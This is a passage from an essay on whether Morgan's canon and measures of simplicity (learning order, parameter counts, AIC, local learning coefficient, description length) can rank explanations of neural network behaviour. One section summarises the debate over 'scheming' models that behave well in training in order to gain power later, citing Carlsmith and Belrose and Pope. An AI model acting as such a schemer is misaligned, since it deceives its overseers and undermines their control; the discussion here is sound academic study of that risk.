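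Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found something like this in small transformers. They trained the networks on sequences drawn from an alphabet of two or three symbols. Each symbol depended only on the one before, with new probabilities for every sequence, so the best strategy was to count pairs of adjacent symbols within the sequence. The networks first guessed uniformly, then counted single symbols for a long time, and then switched quite suddenly to counting pairs. The early solution had apparently delayed the later one, because when the researchers changed the training data to make single-symbol counts useless, the networks skipped the long middle stage and reached the right solution sooner, even when tested on the original kind of data.

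This supports the assumption about advantage but counts against the idea of lower precursors, because the networks could reach the higher process without going through the lower one. Even where the early process would be enough, a finished model may also use a mechanism that training built because it helps with other text. The same difficulty arose for Morgan's dog and the latch.

### Would another network learn in the same order?

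The scale would be useless if the order were different in every network, but for *n*-grams the order is very stable. Belrose and colleagues found that the random starting point made very little difference, and that neither the training procedure nor the size of their image networks changed the basic pattern. The timing is less stable. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but of the two GPT-2 sizes they tested, the smaller went through them earlier. They tested the non-transformer designs only at small sizes.

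The order in which a network learns depends on its data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that networks learn low-order statistics first, but it also describes an experiment in which the ability to learn from context appeared only if items came in bursts and the data included many rare classes. Starting parameters can matter too. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks whose starting state came from simulated evolution learned about ten times faster and did not follow the usual patterns.

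It isn't clear that the early processes come first because they are simple. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) left open which measure of complexity increases during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention the possibility that networks favor whatever patterns are most common in the data, and that simple patterns happen to be common. If so, the scale would rank processes by how often they help predict the training text. The same process could then be lower in a model trained on novels than in one trained on computer code.

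It is also hard to date when a network acquires a process. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the set of parameters for word-pair prediction performed best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the model's behavior had most resembled such prediction. Either date could count as the moment of acquisition. Developers rarely share intermediate checkpoints, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine, so for many well-known models nobody outside the company can find a date at all. For example, the public can't find out whether GPT-4 learned to estimate the length of a list before it learned to count the items.

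### Early learning and the finished model

Even a perfectly stable learning order would not be enough to justify using the canon to favor one explanation over another. Learning a process early would also have to make it more likely that the finished network uses it, but early learning mainly shows that the process was easy to learn or quickly reduced the error.

Image classifiers show that a feature learned early isn't necessarily central to how a network works. Some of their neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons are left over from early training, though researchers once thought they were the key to how the networks work. Saphra points out that networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from forming. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports no consistent relation between how early induction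 heads emerge and how low the model's final error is.

The learning order is also sometimes counterintuitive. Biderman and colleagues describe evidence that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they store the task in their parameters. Some small networks memorize answers before they learn a general rule, but these models first work from the examples in the text and later rely on memory. On the proposed scale, "it stored the task in training" would then be a higher explanation than "it inferred the task from the examples". Hardly anyone who invokes Morgan's canon against a chatbot would accept that ranking.

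Suppose a trained model reads a story that mentions Harry Potter, comes to "Harry" again, and predicts "Potter". It may be using the frequency of the pair in its training data or copying from earlier in the story. It learned the first process earlier in training, but it probably has both by now. Olsson and colleagues test for copying with repeated sequences of random tokens, where stored frequencies don't help. Success on this test shows that the model can copy. To find out whether it copied "Potter", a researcher would have to disable the induction heads, which do the copying, and see whether the prediction changes.

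The order of learning can settle which explanation is right if the model never reached the later stages. If the checkpoint dates from before any induction heads formed, or if the model has only one layer and can't form them, an induction head did not produce "Potter". Morgan imagined animals in this situation.

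## Is a simple theory the same as a theory of a simple mechanism?

Morgan granted that reason often seems the simpler explanation of what an animal does, but he argued that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". In Tony's case, "the dog understands latches" is shorter than Morgan's own explanation, which includes the low wall, the lucky accident and about a dozen outings. Anyone who prefers simple explanations might therefore credit Tony with reason.

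He took his examples from other sciences. Creation by divine command is a far simpler account of living things than evolution. A sudden rift in the ground, like those that opened during earthquakes in Calabria, in southern Italy, would explain the Colorado's canyon more simply than erosion by the river over long ages. Scientists accept the more complicated explanation in both cases.

Morgan's examples show that a short explanation can be false, but he needs to show more than that. A rift is also a fairly simple mechanism, so the canyon example doesn't separate a simple theory from a theory of a simple mechanism. He separates them in his next remark, that anyone who gives the simple explanation by intellect must assume "a correlative complexity in the mental nature of the animal". The explanation is short only because it assumes a mind that can do a great deal.

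Thomas uses the passage to show that Morgan never meant the canon as a rule of parsimony, which seems right. But Thomas also believes that Morgan thought reasoning was a simpler process than learning from experience. The remark about complexity suggests otherwise. Morgan conceded that reason gives the simpler explanation, but he still ranked reasoning as the more complex process.

### Two kinds of simplicity

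A theory is an investigator's description of a system, and it is simple if it is short or makes few assumptions. The system's own mechanism is simple if it has few parts or if the parts carry out few kinds of operation.

People easily slide from one to the other. In a footnote to Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, "simple hypothesis" is shorthand for a hypothesis that appeals to simple processes. That is harmless if readers keep it in mind, but a hypothesis about a simple process may take pages to state. All four combinations occur in AI:

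| | Simple mechanism | Complex mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Short theory** | "It finds the largest number and copies it", of a small network trained to do this | "It predicts the next token", of a large language model |
| **Long theory** | A list of every question and its stored answer, for a program that only looks answers up | A circuit-by-circuit account of how a large language model writes a proof |

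The look-up program resembles Morgan's account of Tony. It has only one kind of operation, but predicting its answers requires the whole list. Similarly, the claim that a language model solved a logic puzzle by matching it to others is incomplete until someone specifies which puzzles the model drew on and what made them similar. The completed claim may be much longer than "it reasoned".

A language model appears in both cells of the right-hand column, so the length of a theory isn't a measure of how complex the system is. "It predicts the next token" is short because it leaves a vast mechanism undescribed. Hussain and colleagues trace the dismissive use of this phrase to a common error, the assumption that a simple training objective must produce a simple system. They point out that by the same reasoning people would be "just next-child producers", since evolution selects for reproduction.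 In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the general strategy of arguing from a model's causal history that it has no mental states, and conclude that it can weaken the case for mental states but doesn't refute it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* draws a related distinction between elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of entity the theory postulates. Parsimony is closer to mechanism simplicity, but it counts only what the theory mentions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that such a count treats a very complex entity the same as a very simple one. A faculty of reason and a single association would each count as one entity.

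### Why each kind of parsimony needs its own defense

Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists have used it both to criticize and to defend the hypothesis that chimpanzees are mind readers. They can do so because they count different things when judging simplicity. The philosopher Mike Dacey examined these conflicting claims in *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016). *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons*, a conference abstract, lists four things that, according to Dacey, psychologists count: processes, energetic demands, structures and inputs.

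Dacey's solution builds on work by Sober, who argues that appeals to parsimony in science often express background theories about a particular subject. On this view, calling a model of an animal's mind more parsimonious means claiming it is more plausible given what researchers already believe about such minds, so the claim is only as well supported as those beliefs. Low energy use is a reason to favor a model if natural selection has limited how much energy brains use. A small number of processes is a reason to favor it if each further process was unlikely to evolve. Evidence for one of these background theories doesn't support the other, so each kind of parsimony must be justified separately. When two kinds conflict, researchers can ask which background theory has better support.

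A dispute about puffins shows how measures of simplicity can conflict. In 2020, three biologists reported that two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, had apparently scratched themselves with sticks, and argued that the birds were using tools. A critic proposed instead that a puffin had scratched itself by accident while playing with a stick. The accident seems simpler because tool use is rare among animals, while herons and cormorants also play with objects. But puffins already select and handle nest material, so tool use might require no new ability. Voudouris points out that the verdict depends on which measure of simplicity a researcher uses. Comparing the lengths of the hypotheses doesn't settle the dispute, since each fits in a sentence.

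Voudouris would still use simplicity for a more modest purpose. Trying to think of a simpler process helps researchers come up with alternatives they might otherwise miss, even if simpler processes are no more likely to be real. They should then choose between the alternatives on other grounds.

The background theories also don't transfer automatically from animals to AI. A standard transformer does almost the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether it is matching a puzzle to ones it has seen before or working out the answer. Energy use therefore can't make the matching explanation lower than the reasoning one, or the reverse, at least within a single pass through the layers.

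### What each kind of simplicity is good for

A simple theory has advantages that don't depend on how the system came to be. For example, it may predict better, because a theory with many adjustable pieces can fit accidents in the data that won't occur again. Dubova (2025) distinguishes this kind of parsimony, low flexibility in fitting data, from having few meaningful components, such as causes or mechanisms, and concludes that parsimony is not a universal guide to scientific progress.

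Simple theories can also be easier to test. The theory that GPT-4 counts letters one by one predicts about the same accuracy for 29 letters as for 30, so GPT-4's far lower accuracy on lists of 29 is strong evidence against it. A longer theory, on which the model counts but then shifts toward familiar numbers, fits the results, but it could have fitted many other results too unless its supporters said beforehand how large the shift would be. Being easier to test is a good reason to try the short theory first, but it is no reason to think that the mechanism is simple, and in this case the short theory credited the model with exact counting.

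A simple mechanism is more probable only if the process that built the system tends to produce simple mechanisms. For a trained network, how probable a mechanism is before anyone observes the network's behavior depends on how often that kind of training produces it. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 networks on the same task, and 900 learn a complex method while 100 learn a simple one. If both methods give the same answers, the odds are nine to one that the next network uses the complex method.

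Morgan's argument has the right form for this purpose because, on Clatterbuck and Sober's reading, it starts from how evolution adds faculties. A similar argument about networks would have to start from how training works. There is evidence that training favors functions that are simple in some sense, but the argument would work only if investigators ranked explanations by simplicity in that same sense.

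### Simple goals and scheming

The distinction matters in a debate about whether training might produce dangerous AI systems. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) weighs an argument that training favors schemers because their goals can be simple. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims needs a goal that matches those aims, which may be intricate. A schemer could have almost any ambitious long-term goal, since good behavior in training would help it gain the power to pursue it. If training favors simple goals, it could therefore produce a schemer with a very simple one.

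In this argument, simplicity has to be a property of the mechanism. Carlsmith considers two measures, the number of parameters a network uses to encode its algorithm and the length of a program that would reproduce the algorithm. The program has to specify everything the algorithm does, whereas an observer's theory can summarize it. "Make paperclips" is a short description of a goal because English has a word for paperclips, but a network may need many parameters to pick out the same objects.

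Carlsmith doubts that simpler goals would save a model much machinery. A capable model would probably already represent what its developers want, and turning that representation into a goal might take little extra machinery. A schemer would also have to use some of its computation to work out when to behave well.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, criticize a related argument based on counting possible goals. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because many more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to behave well for its own sake. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. If a network has learned to label its training pictures as cats or dogs and is given ten new ones, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the new pictures. All are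 consistent with the training examples, but only one is entirely correct. If every way were equally likely, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries, but real networks often do far better.

The counting argument doesn't rely on either kind of simplicity, because it treats the possible goals as equally likely. The reply relies on the fact that training strongly favors some functions over others, which is a claim about mechanisms. The reply shows that counting goals is a poor way to find out whether training favors schemers, but not that training disfavors them.

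Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a "goal slot", a separate component that training could fill with one goal or another. If it has none, the argument from simple goals loses its basis, because a simpler goal would not reduce what the network has to encode. "It wants power" might then be a short description of how the model behaves, but the mechanism behind that behavior could be as complicated as any other.

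### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much an explanation of a network shortens the work of predicting its performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They could test all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and on average the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

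The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. Each increase of one in a number's value multiplies the weight the attention head gives it by about 3.4, so a number gets roughly 480 times as much weight as one that is five lower. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which is usually the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They used this explanation to prove that the networks are accurate. Each proof combines a program, which calculates a score from a network's parameters, with a mathematical argument that the score is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does. An explanation shortens the proof by letting the program check many inputs together. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network harm its accuracy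 as much as they could.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into separate parts | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| An account of how those parts work as well | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies of this kind. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the network gave stronger guarantees for their length.

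Every row of the table concerns the same networks, so the length of a given proof is a property of the investigator's theory. But the mechanism limits how short an accurate proof can be. If a network had stored 16.8 million separate answers, a proof could take few shortcuts. A short proof with a strong guarantee is therefore evidence of an orderly mechanism. Not finding such a proof is weaker evidence of disorder, because the researchers may have missed a pattern.

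The drop to 70.2% points to the main difficulty in applying the method to larger models. Networks contain small irregularities that look like noise to researchers. These may do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. In a network with many components, this allowance can grow until the guarantee is worthless.

The method has since helped with a disagreement that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. Two teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, whose task was to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of shuffling five objects. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Using their own account, which drew on both, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks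 they trained on such shuffles, in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method takes account of several virtues of an explanation at once. A theory does not do well under this method just by being short. "It outputs the largest number" is a very short theory of the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, but the program can't use it to skip any inputs.

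## Does the number of parameters measure simplicity?

Parameters are the easiest thing to count in a neural network, and statisticians have long regarded a theory with fewer of them as simpler. They worry that a theory with many parameters will overfit, meaning that it will fit accidents in the data that won't recur. A curve with ten parameters can pass through any ten points, but it may swing wildly between them and predict an eleventh point badly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that this argument doesn't assume the world is simple. An investigator who gives up some fit for simplicity is trying to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern.

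### The Akaike criterion

In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large the penalty for each parameter should be. His criterion gives every theory a score, and the lowest score wins:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the theory, and *L* is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data according to the theory when those parameters are set to the values that fit best. A better fit lowers the score, and each parameter adds 2 to it. This penalty is needed because the fitted ln *L* overstates how well the theory would fit new data. With plenty of data, fitting a parameter instead of using its true value raises ln *L* by about a half on the original data and lowers it by about a half on a new sample. The fitted ln *L* is therefore too high by about 1 for each parameter.

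Suppose a language model solves 58 of 100 logic puzzles in their usual wording and 52 of 100 reworded ones. One theory is that the wording makes no difference, so the model has the same probability of success on both kinds, estimated at 0.55. A rival theory is that the probability differs between the two, estimated at 0.58 for the usual wording and 0.52 for the reworded puzzles.

| Theory | *k* | ln *L* | AIC |
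|---|---|---|---|
| One chance of success | 1 | −137.63 | 277.26 |
| A separate chance for each wording | 2 | −137.26 | 278.53 |

The second theory fits slightly better, but not by enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameter, so the first theory scores better overall. If the model had solved 65 and 45 puzzles instead, the second theory would have scored better by about 6 points.

Akaike's *k* counts the parameters of the investigator's theory, not those of the system, so in this example *k* is 1 or 2 even though the language model may have billions of parameters. The scores would be the same if a student had given the same answers on the test. An investigator can use the criterion to judge which theory will probably predict better, but not which one describes a simpler mechanism.

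Even for theories, the number of parameters is a rough guide to flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(*αx*), which have one adjustable parameter, *α*. By making the wave oscillate fast enough, an investigator can use such a curve to divide any number of suitably placed points into two classes in any way.

### Networks that can memorize noise

One can also treat a trained network as a statistical theory of its training data, with *k* equal to its total number of parameters. A network with far more parameters than examples should then overfit badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training the same networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones.

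One of these networks had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every photograph. Without any of the usual measures against overfitting, it learned both sets of labels perfectly. It classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly after training on the correct labels, but only 9.78% after training on random labels, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The number of parameters was the same both times, so it can't explain why the network generalized only after training on the correct labels.

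Here Akaike's criterion absurdly ranks random guessing above a network that is right about 86% of the time on new photographs. Both versions of the network fit their training labels almost perfectly, so ln *L* is close to 0 and the AIC is about 3.3 million. A theory with no parameters that gives each class a one-in-ten chance has an AIC of only about 230,000. Statisticians would not use the criterion this way, because Akaike's derivation assumes that there are many more data than parameters and that the data determine each parameter's value. The second assumption can fail even for a language model with more training tokens than parameters.

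### Test error that falls twice

Textbooks used to teach that as a model grows, its error on new examples falls and then rises as it overfits. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the error can then fall again, a pattern they called double descent. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits and varied the size of the layer. The error on new digits peaked at about 40,000 parameters, where the networks became just large enough to fit all the training digits, and fell in larger networks.

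The effect was stronger in a related model that combines fixed random features of the image, with training adjusting only their weights. With 10,000 training digits and 10,000 features, the model fitted every training digit but was useless at classifying new ones. With many more features, it classified new digits better than any of the smaller models.

Belkin and colleagues suggest that a model just large enough to fit the data can fit it only in awkward ways. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. To illustrate this, they fitted two curves to ten data points, one with 40 random features and the other with 4,000. The second curve was visibly smoother, and the overall size of its weights, rescaled for comparison, was about 159, against 695 for the first.

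Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to modern image networks, as Cheng and Spiegel recount in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026). Nakkiran's group also found peaks when they varied the training time or the amount of data, and noisy labels made the peaks higher. They proposed an "effective model complexity", roughly the number of examples a training procedure can fit, and observed that the peak comes where this about equals the number of training examples.

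Cheng and Spiegel's experiments suggest that much of the peak comes from relying on a single setting of the parameters. They trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR10 with 20% of the labels randomized, and the usual peak appeared. They then randomly sampled many parameter settings that fit the data well and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions had no pronounced peak, although the individual networks were just as large.

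Double descent is a counterexample to the idea that more parameters mean more overfitting, but not every network shows it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices, such as stopping training early, suppress it.

### Why older theory allows this

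*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that none of these results requires a new theory of learning. One example is a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150, fitted with a penalty that is heavier for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line. If the data are pure noise, the fit uses the higher powers to match the noise. The polynomial has 151 parameters in both cases, but on the straight-line data it behaves like a model with two.

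Wilson also relies on a result that limits a model's error on new data. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *P* is the weight an investigator gave the learned function before seeing the data. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, *P* will typically be no larger than about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. The square root is then greater than 1, so the limit gives no guarantee, as it should for labels nobody could predict. For the correct labels, *P* can be much larger if the investigator favored suitable functions beforehand.

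Wilson holds that networks prefer simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this preference helps only if it suits the data, and that most of the explanation depends on this condition. Calling the preference simplicity doesn't show that the condition is met. The objection doesn't affect Wilson's point that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a model's solution is, since a model can have a great many parameters and still generalize.

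### Counting the parameters that matter

Several researchers have tried to replace the raw parameter count with an effective one. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses the curvature of the error, or how sharply the error rises as the parameters move in a particular direction. If *c*ᵢ is the curvature in direction *i*, the effective dimensionality is the sum of *c*ᵢ/(*c*ᵢ + *α*) over all directions, where *α* is a fixed cutoff. A steep direction adds nearly 1 and a flat one nearly 0. With curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and a cutoff of 1, three parameters count as about 1.5. Among networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, effective dimensionality closely tracked performance on new data, and it fell as the networks grew.

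Wilson acknowledges that curvature has a drawback. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the curvatures but none of the outputs. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it by how much room there is around a trained network's parameters. Hoogland and colleagues tracked it to divide training into stages.

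To find it, start from the trained parameters, where the error is at a local minimum, and allow the error to rise by a small amount *ε*. Let *V* be the volume of nearby parameter settings that stay within this allowance. As *ε* shrinks, *V* shrinks too, and the local learning coefficient *λ* is the exponent that gives the rate (leaving aside a logarithmic factor that some cases need):

*V* ∝ *ε*^*λ*

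With a single parameter *w* and an error of *w*², the allowed settings run from −√*ε* to √*ε*. This range has length 2*ε*^½, so *λ* is ½. If the error rises like this in each of *d* parameters, *λ* is *d*/2. We can read 2*λ* as an effective number of parameters, which equals the ordinary count when every parameter affects the error in this way. A parameter that makes no difference to the error adds nothing to *λ*, because its allowed range doesn't shrink as *ε* does.

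Some parameters matter only in combination. Lau and colleagues give the example of an error equal to *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. Here *λ* is ¼, so the two parameters effectively count as half a parameter. Halving the allowed error *ε* shrinks the allowed region by about 16%, compared with 50% for an error of *w*₁² + *w*₂².

A network's parameter count can be far larger than its effective count. Take a network with ten inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten outputs, in which each unit outputs only the weighted sum of its inputs. It has 10,000 weights into the hidden layer and 10,000 out of it, for a total of 20,000 parameters. But two successive rounds of weighted sums are equivalent to one, so a 10-by-10 table of 100 numbers determines the network's output for any input. For a typical trained solution *λ* is 50, so the effective count is also 100.

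Nobody can calculate *λ* exactly for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. A program starts at the trained parameters, takes many small random steps while a pull toward the starting point keeps it nearby, and records how much the error rises on average. A small rise means a low *λ*. Theory gives the true value for networks that only compute weighted sums, and the estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. For an ordinary image network, they could only compare estimates with each other. Training settings that improved accuracy on new photographs, such as larger training steps, also gave lower estimates.

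However, a low coefficient doesn't guarantee a simple process. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model that can produce either a very simple function, which returns its input unchanged, or a random table of answers. The coefficient is ½ for the simple function and 1/16 for the random table, because the model stays close to the table over a wide range of parameter values. They consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks are less prone to this problem. Still, it shows that the coefficient measures how easily a particular model can implement a function.

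### Two systems or two explanations

Parameter counts are useful for comparing systems. If two networks of the same design have learned the same task from the same data, a lower local learning coefficient in one is evidence that its solution needs less precise settings. The raw count can also put an upper limit on what a network has memorized. A network with 1,000 32-bit parameters can store at most 32,000 bits, so it can't have memorized 50,000 random labels in ten classes, which take about 166,000 bits.

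Morgan's canon, however, is used to choose between explanations of a single system. When GPT-4 gives the wrong length for a list of letters, one investigator may think that it counted them and another that it estimated. Both explanations are about the same model, which has one parameter count and one local learning coefficient, so neither number can make one explanation lower than the other.

An investigator could instead count only the parameters that each proposed mechanism uses, as Chang and Bergen did for word-pair prediction. But the investigator would first have to find the mechanism in the network, and anyone who had found the mechanism behind GPT-4's answer would no longer need Morgan's canon to choose between explanations.

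The remaining option is to compare the smallest networks that could carry out each process. This gives the two explanations different numbers, but not the ranking that critics of chatbots usually want. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can memorize any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For their photographs, that is about 102,000 parameters. The number grows with every example, while a network that follows a rule may need no more parameters for a million examples than for a thousand. On a large enough task, following the rule would then be a lower explanation than memorizing.

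We can also infer little about what a larger network does from the size of the smallest network that could run a process. The network with 1.6 million parameters had room to memorize all 50,000 labels, and it did so when the labels were random. When the labels were correct, a network of the same size learned something that also worked on new photographs.

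## Does description length measure simplicity?

The image networks that learned correct labels had the same number of parameters as those that learned random ones, but what they learned was simpler. Correct labels follow patterns that random labels lack, so a program can store the correct labels in less space than a plain list would take. Description length, the number of bits needed to specify an object in a fixed code, reflects this difference. It can also give different scores to two explanations of the same model, which a parameter count can't do.

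### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because the program needs only a count and an instruction to print a 1 that many times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them can be much shorter than the list itself.

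The length depends on the programming language, but only within limits. Suppose someone writes an interpreter for Python in another language, Lisp. Putting the interpreter in front of any Python program turns it into a Lisp program that does the same thing. The shortest Lisp program is therefore never longer than the shortest Python program plus the interpreter. An interpreter for Lisp written in Python sets a similar limit in the other direction. This is the idea behind the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages *A* and *B*, meaning languages that can express any computation, there is a constant *C* such that for every *x*

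|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *C*

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the constant *C* becomes negligible only as the data become more complex. Psychological explanations are usually short, so *C* can be larger than the difference in length between them. If *C* is 10,000 bits and two explanations take 300 and 350 bits in one language, another language could easily reverse their order.

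Nobody can calculate *K*(*x*) in general either. To be sure of having the shortest program that prints *x*, one would have to rule out every shorter one, but some programs run forever and no general method identifies them all. Any program that prints *x* gives an upper limit, so people can show that a short description exists by writing one down. Showing that none exists is much harder. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system can't prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Someone who argues that a rival's explanation has no simple version usually can't prove it.

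### Bits for the model and bits for the data

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity. It recommends the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. In its simplest form, the description is a two-part code:

total length = *L*(*H*) − log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*)

*L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the model *H*. The second term is the number of further bits needed to specify the data *D*, given the model. An outcome with probability 1/2 under the model takes one bit to specify, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Making the model one bit longer is worthwhile if it saves more than one bit on the data.

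Parity, for example, is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2¹⁰ strings of ten digits, so a table with one answer for each takes 1,024 bits. The Python rule `lambda s:s.count('1')%2` counts the 1s and gives the remainder after division by two. It has 23 characters, which take only 184 bits at eight bits each.

Suppose a network gives the correct parity for all but 20 of the strings. An investigator can describe its answers by the rule and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes ten bits, so the total is 384 bits, far less than the 1,024 bits needed for a table of the network's answers. At 84 exceptions, the two descriptions would be equally long. Most possible sets of answers can't be shortened like this. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to fill in the table have a program shorter than 1,014 bits.

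A short rule can also match a network's answers without being the rule the network follows. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity and then tested them on longer strings. With ordinary training, a transformer got every training example right but only 56.4% of the longer strings, where guessing would get about half. Another, trained to minimize its description length as well as its errors, got 60.4% of the longer strings, and its parameters took about 2.8 million bits to describe. A solution the researchers built by hand took about 870 bits and got all the longer strings right.

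So a short solution existed, and the training procedure was designed to favor it, but the networks did not learn it. Anyone who had seen only the training examples and preferred the shortest description would have wrongly concluded that the networks computed parity.

### How to measure a trained network

A trained network can be described by listing its parameters, but this takes far too many bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes for the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR10. In its setup, Alice has the photographs and their labels, Bob has only the photographs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a network to encode them, but Bob must then be able to obtain the same network.

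| Method | Bits | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Send the labels without a model | 166,000 | 10% |
| Send a network, with 32 bits per parameter | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Send a network with compressed parameters | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Code the labels while a network learns them | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The last method is the prequential code. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on exactly how to train them. Alice sends the first few labels without using the network. Both then train their networks on those labels, and Alice uses the improved predictions to send the next batch in fewer bits. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. Alice never sends a parameter, but Bob ends up with the same trained network. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, this method reduced the bits needed to send the labels from 199,000 to 4,100.

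Blier and Ollivier proved that any code for random labels will almost certainly need nearly as many bits as a plain list of them, even if a network eventually memorizes every label.

The prequential code covers both the labels and the network, so it doesn't directly give the length of the network alone. A natural estimate of that length is the total minus the bits needed to encode the labels if Bob had the finished network from the start. Blier and Ollivier interpreted this difference as the information that the trained parameters contain about the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) considered this argument only heuristic. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, they proved that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average difference is an upper limit on one measure of the parameters' description length. In their experiments on CIFAR10 and a similar collection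 with 100 classes, the difference also had correlations above 0.9 with the networks' error on new photographs.

Compressing the parameters can work better than the table suggests. Much of what the parameters store is noise from the random starting values and the training procedure. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) removed detail from the parameters as long as the network's error hardly changed, then compressed what remained. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simple compression. The team used this method to follow grokking, in which a network that at first fits only its training examples later learns to solve new ones.

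All these methods give one number for a whole network. To compare two explanations of the network's behavior, an investigator has to write each one as a program, add the exceptions and count the bits, as with parity. Hardly anyone who argues about whether a language model reasons has done this for either explanation.

### Do networks favor simple functions?

Even a perfect measure of description length would support Morgan's canon only if shorter explanations were more often true. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the best evidence that something like this holds for neural networks.

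They studied functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 strings of seven binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They randomly set the parameters of an untrained ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They couldn't calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string and estimated its complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is related to the method used in zip files.

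The probability of a function fell steeply as its complexity rose, roughly as

*P*(*f*) ∝ 2^(−*K*(*f*))

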